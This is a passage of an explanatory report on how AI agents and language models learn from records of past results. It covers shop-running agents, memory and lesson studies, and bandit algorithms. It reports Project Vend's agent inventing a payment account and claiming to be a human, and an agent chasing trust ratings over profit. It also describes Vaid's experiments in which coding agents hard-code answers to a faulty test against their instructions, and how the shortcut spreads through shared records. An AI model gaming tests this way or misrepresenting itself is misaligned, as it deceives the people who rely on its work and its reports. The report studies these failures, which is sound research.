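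Firms that share a hiring program don't necessarily leave more people without work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if ten firms rank applicants identically and each has one job, the first firm hires the top applicant, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. Ten people get jobs, just as they would if the firms disagreed, though not the same ten. This argument assumes a fixed number of jobs, and it is less reassuring for a group that the shared ranking always puts last.

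Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the loss of exploration. They prove that, when the task is long enough, a group of greedy choosers is more likely to miss the better of two options if its members share one record than if they keep separate ones. In their hiring simulations, firms with different initial information lost less payoff than firms that all started from the same small sample, and firms that pooled their different samples did best.

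The two-town example shows why pooling can help. If ten employers each hired one person from each town and then combined their results, Weston's record would rest on ten hires instead of one. Weston might have seven successes to Easton's eight, a false gap of 10 points instead of 79. But a greedy rule could still stop hiring from Weston, so employers would need to explore even with more data.

### Feedback loops under the EU's AI Act

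Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs affect the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. Bommasani and colleagues note that the Act treats AI systems for employment as high-risk by default.

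It is less clear whether a language model that learns from a record in its prompt "continues to learn" in this sense. The Act doesn't define the phrase, though its introductory text describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. A developer could argue that the model doesn't continue to learn, because its weights stay fixed and only the input changes. But the hiring system also includes the program that keeps the record, and after one bad hire that system may reject an applicant it would have accepted the day before. Treating this as continued learning fits the purpose of the rule better, because the model's hiring choices determine which results appear in its next prompt.

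The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed it to December 2, 2027 for hiring systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

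## Agents that work from long records: a shop and a team of programmers

A hiring record with one line per hire fits easily into a prompt. But an agent, a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself, can produce thousands of messages, orders and notes in a few weeks. Often these don't all fit in its prompt, so its later choices also depend on which parts of the record it still has and in what form.

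### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a month in 2025 when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, built the system and sent people to restock the shelves. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, all with real money. Because the full history would not fit in the prompt, Claudius had a tool for keeping notes, such as balances and cash-flow forecasts.

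The shop lost money. Its customers were nearly all Anthropic employees, many of whom tried to talk Claudius into bargains. Claudius gave out discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted and gave some items away. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, metal cubes became popular, and Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many cubes and offered them for less than it had paid.

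Claudius also gave employees 25% off, which loses money on any item priced less than a third above its cost. For example, an item that cost $2.40 and was priced at $3 would normally earn 60 cents but would lose 15 cents with the discount. When an employee pointed out that 99% of the customers qualified, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

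Anthropic cites this as a case of Claudius failing to learn from its mistakes, but the cause is unclear. The conversation may have dropped out of the prompt without Claudius saving a useful note about it. Customers also kept asking for discounts, and Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree. Or the model may have had the losses in its prompt and given them too little weight. Only the last explanation would be a bias in learning from outcomes, and Anthropic doesn't report what the prompt contained when the discounts came back.

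The feedback may also have made discounts look better than they were. A discounted sale brings in money and a grateful customer, but the shop never finds out whether the customer would have paid full price.

Other faults had little to do with past results. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and for a day or so it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic's report also contains no evidence of relative value bias. Showing that bias would require more than one run, with products that had each outsold a different rival and then competed with each other.

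### How the shop stopped losing money

*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's follow-up that December, covers the second phase, which used newer Claude models and more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared as this phase went on.

Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item in stock. It also had software for tracking customers and orders, and it could collect payment before placing an order. When someone asked for a new product, its instructions required it to check the price and delivery time before answering. Anthropic counts this check among the most effective changes, although it led to higher prices and longer waits. Such a check works even if the agent has learned nothing from its earlier losses. In the slot-machine tasks, changing the layout of the record was enough to change a model's choices, and showing Claudius an item's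 cost when it set the price probably helped too.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent running on the same underlying model. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunds and credits give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part, so the number of discounts alone would have made the manager look successful. The manager refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite the manager.

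The models, tools and instructions all changed between the two phases, and the employees grew tired of pressing for deals, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of several companies. They had sold over $14,000 of goods, but none had made a meaningful profit. In the worst episode, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold $50 of store credit for $1 during a "happy hour". One customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. The agent eventually cancelled orders after being asked whether it could afford the offer, so much of the loss was never realized.

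This agent had been starting its messages with ratings for trust and business because another customer had asked it to. It gave the buyer of the $50,000 credit 10 out of 10 for both. Andon Labs thinks the agent was pursuing these ratings more than profit. If so, it was responding to feedback that improved as the shop's position got worse. Reminding agents of the profit goal helped.

Some later failures look like simple loss of the record. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened in April 2026. In its first weeks the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. The agent bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and it ordered too much bread on some days and none in time on others. An Andon Labs employee explained that the agent lost track of old orders once they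 no longer fitted in its prompt. By November the café still made no profit and was selling to fewer than ten customers on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Even a perfect memory would not have solved the shortage of customers. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes another agent, at a San Francisco store, that lost track of a staff policy it had written itself.

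Tests of the newest models have not yet shown whether better agents would learn from a long record of sales. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five small businesses, and all 15 lost money. But the businesses made only 12 sales in total over the 77 hours, which left the agents very little to learn from.

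### Full histories and short lessons

When a history is too long for the prompt, a designer can keep parts of it or have a model condense it into lessons. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which of these two kinds of record agents actually use. They studied four published systems that store experience and add some of it to the prompt for each new task. Raw experience is a step-by-step log of an earlier successful attempt. Condensed experience is general advice that a model has drawn from earlier attempts, such as looking up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous.

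The researchers damaged one kind of experience at a time and measured how often the agents still completed their tasks. They shuffled the steps in the logs, blanked them out or swapped in logs from unrelated tasks. They also garbled the advice or replaced it with strings of symbols. The table shows some results for teams of agents on 134 simulated household chores.

| What the researchers changed | Model | Success before | Success after |
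|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled the steps in the agents' own logs | GPT-5.2 | 75.4% | 47.0% |
| Replaced prepared example logs with unrelated ones | Qwen3 (235B) | 78.4% | 47.8% |
| Blanked out the agents' own logs | Qwen3 (235B) | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Replaced the advice with symbols | Qwen3 (235B) | 78.4% | 77.6% |

After the last change, the agents completed one fewer chore out of 134. Results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a question-answering test, where it scored 53 with the original advice and between 47 and 56 with damaged versions. One of the four systems stores only advice. Removing the advice section from its prompt lowered success, but filling the section with nonsense mostly did little harm. The advice also had little effect on the Qwen3 models' output, according to a measure of how strongly each part of the prompt affects it.

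Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents rely on raw histories and often disregard condensed lessons. But they measure task success, and corrupting useless advice may not reduce success even if the model reads it carefully. For example, a capable model hardly needs to be told to check a person's exact name. So the study gives good evidence that this sort of advice adds little, but weaker evidence that agents would ignore a more specific lesson.

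Some lessons clearly do affect choices. In Nakayashiki's experiment, a note about one unlucky failure made models pick the worse tool far more often. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the refund due on a cancelled order. One of its stored lessons advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent followed this advice and reported a refund of $2,126.32, which the grader failed as incomplete. Without the lessons, it opened the details and reported $365.42, which the grader accepted. A lesson that names an action can evidently change what an agent does, whether or not the lesson suits the case.

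The agent's strong reliance on raw histories doesn't prove that it learned from outcomes either. The logs came from successful attempts, so the agent couldn't use them to compare good results with bad ones. They did show how to do a chore step by step, and copying those steps would help even if the agent ignored the outcome. Kwon and colleagues' test with reversed rewards also supports this interpretation.

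A lesson may have no effect even when it is in the prompt. Designers of systems that store lessons can test for this by running the same tasks with the lessons replaced by nonsense. If the results don't change, the lessons are probably doing nothing. Zhao and colleagues recommend making lessons specific to the task and supplying them when the agent needs them. Keeping the results behind each lesson would also help, because a later reader could tell whether it is based on one failure or fifty. In a shop, "avoid unwise discounts" may be less useful than showing the agent, when it sets a price, the item's cost and the loss on its last discounted sale.

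### A shortcut that passes the test

An agent that copies past successes will also copy whatever the system wrongly counted as a success. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments in which AI programmers made 20,111 submissions in total. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

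Each agent had to write a short program and could run a set of visible tests on it, one of which was wrong. As a made-up example, a test for a program that adds two numbers might expect 2 + 3 to equal 6, so a correct program would fail it. The agent could pass by adding a line that returns 6 whenever the inputs are 2 and 3, but the instructions forbade such special cases and asked the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

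In the team experiments, agents could also open a file with their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled each entry as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't.

| What the agent submits | Label in the record | Did it follow the employer's rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | Rejected | Yes |
| Explanation that the task can't be completed | Rejected | Yes |
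| Program with a special case for the faulty test | Accepted | No |

If acceptance counts as the reward, the shortcut scores 1 and honest work scores 0. Given this record, the greedy rule, UCB and an ideal statistician would all choose the shortcut. Better learning can't solve this, because the recorded reward favors the opposite of what the employer wanted. The agents needed to put the written rule ahead of the results.

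Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When lone agents got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record but without the sentence.

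Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted shortcut in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because teams with a clean record after the first round may have had problems on which Luna seldom cheats anyway. Vaid avoided this problem in other experiments by planting the shortcuts. The table shows how often three models cheated.

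| Model | No accepted shortcut in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large, and it appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted shortcut, so it had evidently noticed the problem. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and in other research Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied such shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

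### Labels, warnings and notes

Marking a shortcut as rejected only partly deterred the agents, though it should have deterred them more if they were simply learning from outcomes. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate lowered Luna's copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 shortcuts, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

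Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted label as permission, and they often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. The record also gives them a method, because it contains code that passes a test no correct program can pass. The method is still useful after a rejection, because the agent can run the visible tests itself and see the copied code pass. The explanations are compatible, and the experiments give some support to each.

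Warnings helped most when the record carried no labels. In one experiment without labels, a chat message from an honest teammate, naming the faulty test and the rule, reduced the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another, one warning reduced the number from 61 to 12 out of 80, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the record labelled the shortcut as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% after the same warning with no label. The warning's location also mattered, as a note inside the record from an honest agent explaining why it had stopped work made almost no difference.

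Seeing a shortcut accepted could also affect an agent's next job. Agents that had seen this cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted shortcut and 32% after an empty record, a gap that chance could easily produce with 168 agents in each group. The weak influence of condensed notes was an advantage here, because they mostly didn't pass on the cheating.

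Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one programming problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. So a planted shortcut doesn't always spread, and two problems are too few to estimate how often it does.

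In these tasks, passing the tests also always conflicted with following the rules. In most software projects, most tests are correct, so acceptance is usually a reasonable sign of good work, and a record of accepted code can teach an agent something useful. The danger is that bad work that gets accepted looks like any other success in the record. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it also passes hidden tests. That would catch a special case written for one visible test, unless the hidden tests contain the same mistake.

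## When biased learning lowers payoffs, and what reduces the loss

Biased learning cost nothing in some of these tasks and wiped out the whole profit in others. Three numbers explain most of the difference:

loss per decision = (share of decisions in which the bias points the wrong way) × (error rate in those decisions) × (average payoff gap where errors occur).

In the first slot-machine study by Hayes and colleagues, six of the 28 pairings (21%) were conflict pairs. GPT-4 Turbo chose the poorer machine in 55% of them, and each mistake cost $4.51 on average. Spread across all pairings, these mistakes cost $0.53 a choice (.214 × .55 × $4.51), or 1.8% of the best possible $30. If every pairing were a conflict pair, the loss would be $2.48 a choice, or 8.6% of the $29 that the better machines in those pairs pay on average.

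The last factor has to be the gap between the machines in the pairs where the model errs. The machines in the conflict pairs are $7 apart on average, but GPT-4 Turbo made most of its mistakes where the gap was only $3, so using $7 would give a loss of $0.83, which is more than 50% too high.

The same calculation works for several of the other tasks:

| Case | Bias points the wrong way | Error rate there | Gap | Loss per decision | Share of best payoff |
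|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two planets, equal odds | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, slot machines | 21% | 55% | $4.51 | $0.53 | 1.8% |
| Same, differences stated | 21% | 81% | $5.84 | $1.01 | 3.4% |
| Tool choice after a note about bad luck | 100% | 12% | at least 15 points | at least 1.7 points | about 2% |
| OLMo, clothes with reversed ranks | 100% | 100% | 50 points | 50 points | 67% |
| GPT-4, low-margin stock orders | 100% | 100% | 201 francs | 201 francs | 179% |

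The percentages in the first column depend mostly on the task. Experimenters studying a bias build tasks in which it leads to worse choices, so most of the percentages would be lower in ordinary use.

### What makes the loss larger or smaller

Relative value bias can do harm only when options move into new choice sets. A retailer might compare the best-selling shirt from a quiet shop with the second-best from a busy one, for example. If there are *k* pairs, each paying more than the one before, and every new pairing is equally likely, the share of conflict pairs is

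(*k* − 1) / (4*k* − 2).

That gives 21% for four pairs and never reaches 25%.

A larger gap makes each mistake more expensive but also easier to avoid. GPT-4 Turbo lost about $2.57 per choice in the $3 conflict pairs, $2.84 in the $9 pairs and $1.50 in the $15 pair. When the record stated the differences, Llama 2 hardly responded to the size of the gap, and its loss per choice rose from about $2.60 at $3 to $7.50 at $9 and $12 at $15.

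Names can change how often a bias leads to a worse choice. In Austin and colleagues' clothing task, Qwen lost 2 points per choice with helpful real-world names and 43 with misleading ones.

Partial feedback lowers payoffs most in long tasks, because a chooser that has stopped trying the best option keeps losing at the same rate. In the tests for *DORA Explorer*, a small Llama 3.1 model lost 36 points over 200 button presses and 90 over 500, or 0.18 points per press in both cases. The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) lost 13.7 and 17.6. Full feedback prevents this lock-in but doesn't remove relative value bias, which appeared in the slot-machine task even though the record listed both machines' results.

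A harmless habit can lower a model's payoff when the odds change. In the equal-odds planet game in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, DeepSeek and Gemini left a planet after only 3% of failed visits, which did no harm because both planets were equally good. But suppose one planet had a 75% chance of gold and the other 25%, and the odds then swapped while the models were on the better planet. At the same switching rate, they would stay for another 1/(.75 × .03), or about 44 visits, and find gold about 22 fewer times than if they had switched immediately. GPT-4.1, which switched after 9% of failures, would find gold about seven fewer times. The study didn't test such a change, and a model might switch sooner after a sudden run of failures.

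There is little direct evidence on changing payoffs. In one *LatentGym* (2026) run, Gemini played ten games with five buttons, and the best button alternated between red and purple. Gemini never learned the pattern, and it scored zero in the four games where it picked a wrong button. *LatentGym* attributes these errors to a preference for red, but red was the correct button in two of those four games.

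Biased learning doesn't lower payoffs when the options are equally good or when the bias favours the better one. It can still leave other people worse off, like the Weston applicants who got one job out of 40.

### Why models can look both stubborn and overreactive

The models in the planet game barely reacted to failure. Models ordering stock chased the latest demand, and models planning laboratory experiments changed their beliefs too much. These findings seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things:

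| Task | What counted as a reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two planets | Going to the other planet after a failed visit | Rare |
| Stock orders | Moving the order towards the last demand, by any amount | Usual after a large miss |
| Laboratory work | A change in beliefs, inferred from written reasoning | Too large, then partly reversed |

When a model chooses between two planets, its beliefs can change a lot before its choice does. Suppose it expects gold on 75% of visits to X and 25% of visits to Y, and corrects 30% of its error after each result. One failure on X lowers that expectation to 53%, a second to 37% and a third to 26%, so X still looks better. The model would switch only after a fourth failure in a row. A stock order has no such threshold, because even the smallest move towards the last demand affects the payoff.

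The equal-odds game makes switching even less likely. In the fitted learning rule, an unvisited planet keeps its starting value of 0, and failures can never push the visited planet's value below 0. After one find, a chooser that always took the higher value would never leave that planet, however fast it learned.

The fitted learning rates of .09 to .33 are high by some standards. In a simple average, each new result has less weight when it arrives than the one before it did, and the hundredth has a weight of 1/100. If the odds stay the same, a fixed rate of .2 is therefore too low for the first few results and much too high by the hundredth.

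One model can also show both faults, one after the other. The learning rates fitted by Hayes and colleagues suggest that models learn more from results that support their choices. If so, an early success quickly raises a model's expectation of an option, and later failures lower it slowly.

The stock-ordering results also don't always show "chasing". Liu and colleagues report that when GPT-4o started with the high-margin product, it moved its order away from the last demand after 83% of its smallest misses. A better comparison would collect both a choice and a numerical estimate from the same model after every result.

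### When a language model is needed

The easiest remedies change the prompt. Asking models for expected payoffs nearly removed the slot-machine bias, whereas warnings about names helped only some models. A more thorough remedy is to let an algorithm make the choice instead of the model.

Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, tested when that works. They simulated a film recommendation service in which each decision came with information about the user and the films, some of it text. They compared three designs:

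- **Algorithm only.** Software converts any text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A numerical bandit algorithm learns from these numbers. One such algorithm is LinUCB, a version of UCB that predicts payoffs from the features of each case.
- **Model picks.** The language model reads the record and chooses.
- **Model predicts.** The language model predicts each option's payoff several times. A program adds the spread of the predictions to their average and picks the highest total.

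The table shows average regret over five runs. The "model predicts" column gives the better of two versions, which flatters that design a little.

| What determined the payoff | LinUCB | Thompson sampling | Model picks | Model predicts | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the text | 10.2 | 14.9 | 11.5 | 2.6 | 27.6 |
| A language model's rating | 43.2 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 130.4 |
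| Numbers, linear formula | 36.6 | 54.0 | 190.0 | 54.2 | 256.2 |
| Numbers, odd-even rule | 181.6 | 152.8 | 346.6 | 150.0 | 297.2 |
| Numbers, powers | 351.9 | 317.1 | 302.7 | 374.2 | 568.2 |
| Numbers, complex formula | 23.0 | 72.9 | 43.7 | 23.2 | 297.5 |

The language model clearly helped only in the first row. Its lead in the second is small compared with the variation between runs, and a language model had also set the payoffs. In the other four rows, one of the two algorithms did about as well as the best language-model design, or better. But it wasn't always the same algorithm, so a designer could still pick the wrong one. With the odd-even rule, the model that made the choices directly did worse than random choice.

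The systems also sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories, with a reward for each correct answer. Algorithms working from embeddings often matched or beat the language models on this task too.

Berdica and colleagues derive a two-step test from these results. The first step is to check whether the payoff depends on judging what a text means, beyond its similarity to other texts. If it does, they recommend a language model. If it depends only on numbers or structure, they recommend an algorithm. When the answer is unclear, the second step is to run LinUCB with embeddings of increasing length, from 2 numbers up to 768. If LinUCB's accuracy levels off close to the language model's at a short or medium length, the language model isn't worth its cost.

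The study reports that the LinUCB runs cost orders of magnitude less than a language-model agent. This is plausible, because five predictions for each of 77 options would take 385 answers per decision. But the second step still needs a language-model score for comparison, so a company would have to run the model on at least a sample of cases. The study also used only small open models (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion), and stronger ones might justify their cost more often.

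Another weakness of the "model predicts" design is that the spread of repeated answers shows how consistent the model is rather than how much evidence it has. If the model is consistently wrong about an untried option, that option would get almost no extra credit for uncertainty.

### Restoring exploration without training

Sometimes an algorithm can't take over because nobody can list the options in advance. In a text adventure game, for instance, the player can type almost anything. Making the model's word choice more random is a common way to get more variety, but different words may describe the same action or no valid action.

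DORA (short for Diversity-Oriented Ranking of Actions) adds randomness to the choice between whole actions instead. The model lists up to 20 possible actions, and a program scores each one using the probabilities that the model assigned to its words:

score = 0.8 × average − 0.2 × variance.

Both quantities are calculated from the logarithms of those probabilities and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second term penalises actions in which some words fit much worse than others, often a sign of a garbled command. The program then picks an action at random, with a probability proportional to

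e^(λ × score).

At λ = 0, every action on the list is equally likely to be chosen. In the button task, λ rises from 0 to 40 but is only about 3 at the halfway point. At that point, an action that scores 0.1 higher than another is 1.35 times as likely to be chosen. By the end, the same difference in score makes it 55 times as likely.

The best button gives a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%, the same rates as in the five-button task that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used. Each language-model row is an average of 20 runs with the small Llama.

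| Chooser | Runs that never pressed the best button in the second half | Regret over 500 presses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no randomness | 90% | 90.0 |
| Llama, very random word choice | 0% | 34.6 |
| Llama with DORA | 0% | 28.7 |
| Greedy rule | 47% | 48.5 |
| UCB | 1% | 17.6 |

DORA cut the loss from 30% of the best possible payoff to just under 10%. Making the model's word choice very random achieved most of this gain over 500 presses, but over 200 presses it led to a regret of 28.5, compared with 15.3 for DORA. In a harder task with nine buttons, DORA reduced regret from 131 to 46, about the same regret as the greedy rule's.

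UCB did better in all these tests and needs only a few lines of code, so there is little reason to use DORA for a short list of options. DORA is better suited to text games, where the model itself decides at each step whether to explore and how widely. In the TextWorld cooking games, Qwen2.5 scored 45% with DORA and 31% with the best other prompting method. A 70-billion-parameter Llama improved less, from 67% to 71%. In the hardest games, which were long adventures written by people, DORA was never the best method, and no method scored above 6%.

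How the actions are ranked matters as much as which actions are on the list. When the program picked at random from Qwen's lists, the TextWorld score fell to 15%, about half of Qwen's score with a plain prompt.

DORA used about twice as many tokens as a prompt that simply encouraged exploration. It also needs the model's word probabilities, which most commercial providers don't supply. Its score measures the model's confidence, so it may do little for an option that the model rarely chooses because of its name. The tests don't show whether this happens, because the buttons were named only by colour.

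### Dividing the work in one deployment

Suppose an online shop gets 500 complaints a year about late parcels. It wants to find out which of five responses, such as a voucher or a refund of the delivery charge, most often settles the matter. Assume that all five cost about the same. Chen and colleagues break a bandit system down into six parts, which the shop could assign as follows:

| Part | Who does it |
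|---|---|
| Objective | Staff decide what counts as success, such as no further complaint within a month |
| Options | The language model reads old complaints and proposes responses, and staff approve five |
| Environment | Staff judge whether success rates are likely to change over the year |
| Reward | The language model reads each customer's reply and records whether the matter is settled |
| Allocation of trials | UCB keeps the averages and the margins for uncertainty |
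| Final decision | The program sends the response with the highest UCB score |

The language model does the reading and inventing, and the algorithm does the counting. Other experiments mostly support this division. Baek and colleagues found that two of their three models earned more on the H&M data when they only forecast demand and software set the order. When Choi and colleagues gave Qwen precomputed UCB scores, it stopped getting stuck on the worse peer. In the laboratory tasks, though, a statistical tool didn't reliably improve results.

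The button task gives a rough estimate of the losses. Suppose one response settles 60% of complaints, the other four settle 40%, and each settled complaint is worth $10. Over 500 complaints, the best possible result is $3,000. UCB would lose about $176, DORA about $287, and the small Llama choosing by itself about $900. A stronger model would probably lose less, but it would have to do very well to beat a free algorithm such as UCB.

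The shop can also use the model's predictions as a starting point. Suppose the model predicts that a response will succeed only 30% of the time, and the program counts this prediction as four imaginary complaints. If the response then settles 12 of its first 20 real complaints, the combined average is (1.2 + 12)/24, or 55%, which is close to the observed 60%. The wrong prediction then has little effect, provided that the program tries the response those 20 times.

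Letting the model read the replies carries a different risk. If it misreads one reply in ten regardless of which response was sent, the recorded success rates become 58% and 42%, and the best response still comes out ahead. But if it often mistakes polite thanks for a voucher for a sign that the matter is settled, vouchers could come out ahead because of these errors, and UCB would then send more of them. Staff should therefore check a separate sample of replies for each response.

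If success rates change during the year, the program should rely mainly on recent results. With only 20 complaints a year, the shop would try each response about four times, too few to tell a 60% success rate from a 40% one. It might do just as well using the model's first suggestion.

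## Why artificial tests may overstate or understate the harm

Hayes and colleagues set up their slot-machine experiment so that some machines that had been the best choice would stop being best in the transfer test. They also withheld results during that test so that the models couldn't correct themselves. Studies of people use the same arrangement. The researchers caution that such conditions may be rare outside the laboratory, so it is unclear how often the bias would do harm there. There are several other reasons to expect a smaller loss in ordinary use, and some to expect a larger one.

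### Planted conflict pairs

The task with machines paying $15 to $36 contains more conflict pairs than chance would produce. Its four pairs form a ladder, in which both machines of one pair pay more than both machines of the pair below. Every two pairs in the ladder therefore produce a conflict, which makes six conflict pairs. Pairing the same eight machines at random would create only two on average, because two pairs conflict only if the best two of their four machines are partners. The best machine is equally likely to be paired with any of the other three, so the chance of this is one in three.

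Random pairs would also make the conflicts milder, with an average gap of $5.40 instead of the ladder's $7. Someone who got every conflict pair wrong and everything else right would lose $1.50 a choice in the ladder, but only about $0.39 with random pairs.

Real options often do fall into groups where every option in one group outperforms every option in another. For example, a city shop takes more orders than a village shop whatever the two of them offer, so both of the city shop's offers may outsell both of the village shop's. But much of that difference comes from the shops, so a model that prefers the village's better seller to the city's worse seller may be correct.

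### When the winner in a weak market is the better offer

Suppose a company has tried two offers in each of two shops:

| Shop | Offer | Orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| Village | Free delivery | 18 |
| Village | 10% off | 15 |
| City | 10% off | 24 |
| City | Voucher | 21 |

The company now wants to choose between free delivery and the voucher. The voucher has the higher average, 21 orders a day against 18, and would be the right choice if these were slot machines. But the 10% discount ran in both shops and brought 9 more orders in the city, so the city shop itself seems to add 9 orders. Compared with the discount, free delivery brought 3 more orders and the voucher 3 fewer. If offers work equally well in both places, free delivery should bring 6 more orders a day than the voucher in the same shop, and a chooser that compares raw averages would lose those orders by picking the voucher.

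A company won't always have an offer that ran in both places. Suppose the four offers were all different. The shops' averages, 16.5 and 22.5, are 6 orders apart, and the record can't reveal how much of that comes from the shops and how much from the offers. If *s* is the share that comes from the shops, free delivery's advantage over the voucher in the same shop is

(18 − 21) + 6*s* = 6*s* − 3.

Free delivery is therefore the better offer if the shops account for more than half of the difference. The voucher is better by 3 orders at *s* = 0, and free delivery is better by 3 orders at *s* = 1.

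The slot-machine prompts give no reason to think that a machine pays more because of its position or the machine beside it, so *s* is zero and choosing the $18 machine over the $21 one is a mistake. In a real company, the same preference for past winners might sometimes beat an algorithm that averages raw sales, but it would help reliably only if the model showed it just where the setting matters. The experiments give little reason to expect this. GPT-4 Turbo's preference nearly disappeared when each result had its own line and grew when the record stated the differences, although these changes added no information about the machines.

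### People adjust to the comparisons they expect

People seem able to make some of this adjustment. *Human value learning and representation reflect rational adaptation to task demands* (Juechems, Altun and colleagues, 2022) starts from the advantages of learning relative values. A brain can represent only a limited number of values precisely. An animal that codes each feeding place relative to its neighbour can tell a place worth 20 from one worth 21 as easily as it tells 5 from 6. This is a disadvantage only if it later has to compare the 6 with the 20.

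In the first of two experiments, participants advised makers of replica cars and antiques on which items to produce. They learned the market prices of six items, presented in three fixed pairs, by clicking on the items as often as they liked. Each click showed one sale price. They then made decisions without feedback. One group chose only within the pairs it had learned, while the other also faced new pairings. Both groups then learned a second set of six items in the same way, so they differed only in what the first round had led them to expect.

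A surprise test then offered every possible pair from the second set. The group that had met new pairings chose the more valuable item more often, by somewhere between 3 and 20 percentage points. In the conflict pairs, an item worth about 280 that had beaten a partner worth 250 was offered against items worth about 300 and 320 that had lost to more valuable partners. The group that knew only fixed pairs preferred the 280 item to both. The other group leaned slightly towards the more valuable items, although for the 300 item the difference between the groups could be chance.

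So a bias in a transfer test may come from a sensible way of learning that doesn't suit the test. This is a better defence of people than of language models, because a person has to decide what to remember before knowing which comparisons will come up, while a model in the slot-machine task has every result in its prompt when the new question arrives and can work out the averages then. Still, *Human value learning* suggests an easy experiment. Adding a few mixed pairings to the learning phase would show whether the model's bias shrinks as people's did.

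### What feedback would correct

If the models had seen results during the transfer test, they might have corrected their mistakes. The learning rule that Hayes and colleagues fitted can be used to estimate roughly how quickly. With the average settings for the plain record, the starting expectation is .307 for the $18 machine and .297 for the $21 machine. Suppose a model now chooses between the two repeatedly and the record shows both results. The $18 machine loses each round, so its results are worth .198, while those of the $21 machine are worth .406. Even at the low learning rate for results that contradict a choice, one round puts the $21 machine ahead. For a record with comparisons, where the starting values are .422 and .248, it takes three rounds.

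This is a good reply when a company repeats a decision often and can see what the other option would have earned. Under partial feedback, the only new information is that the $18 machine paid about $18 again. This matches the model's existing record, so the preference can persist. Some decisions, such as which of two factories to close, are made only once.

### Reasoning and newer models

The slot-machine prompts told models not to give explanations. Writing out their reasoning probably helps models use the results they have, but it may help less with deciding which results to collect.

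*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated these two skills. In its game, one of four buttons turns red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked at random, and then names the 90% button. Presses earn nothing, unlike in a standard bandit task. An ideal player succeeds in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, much the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini.

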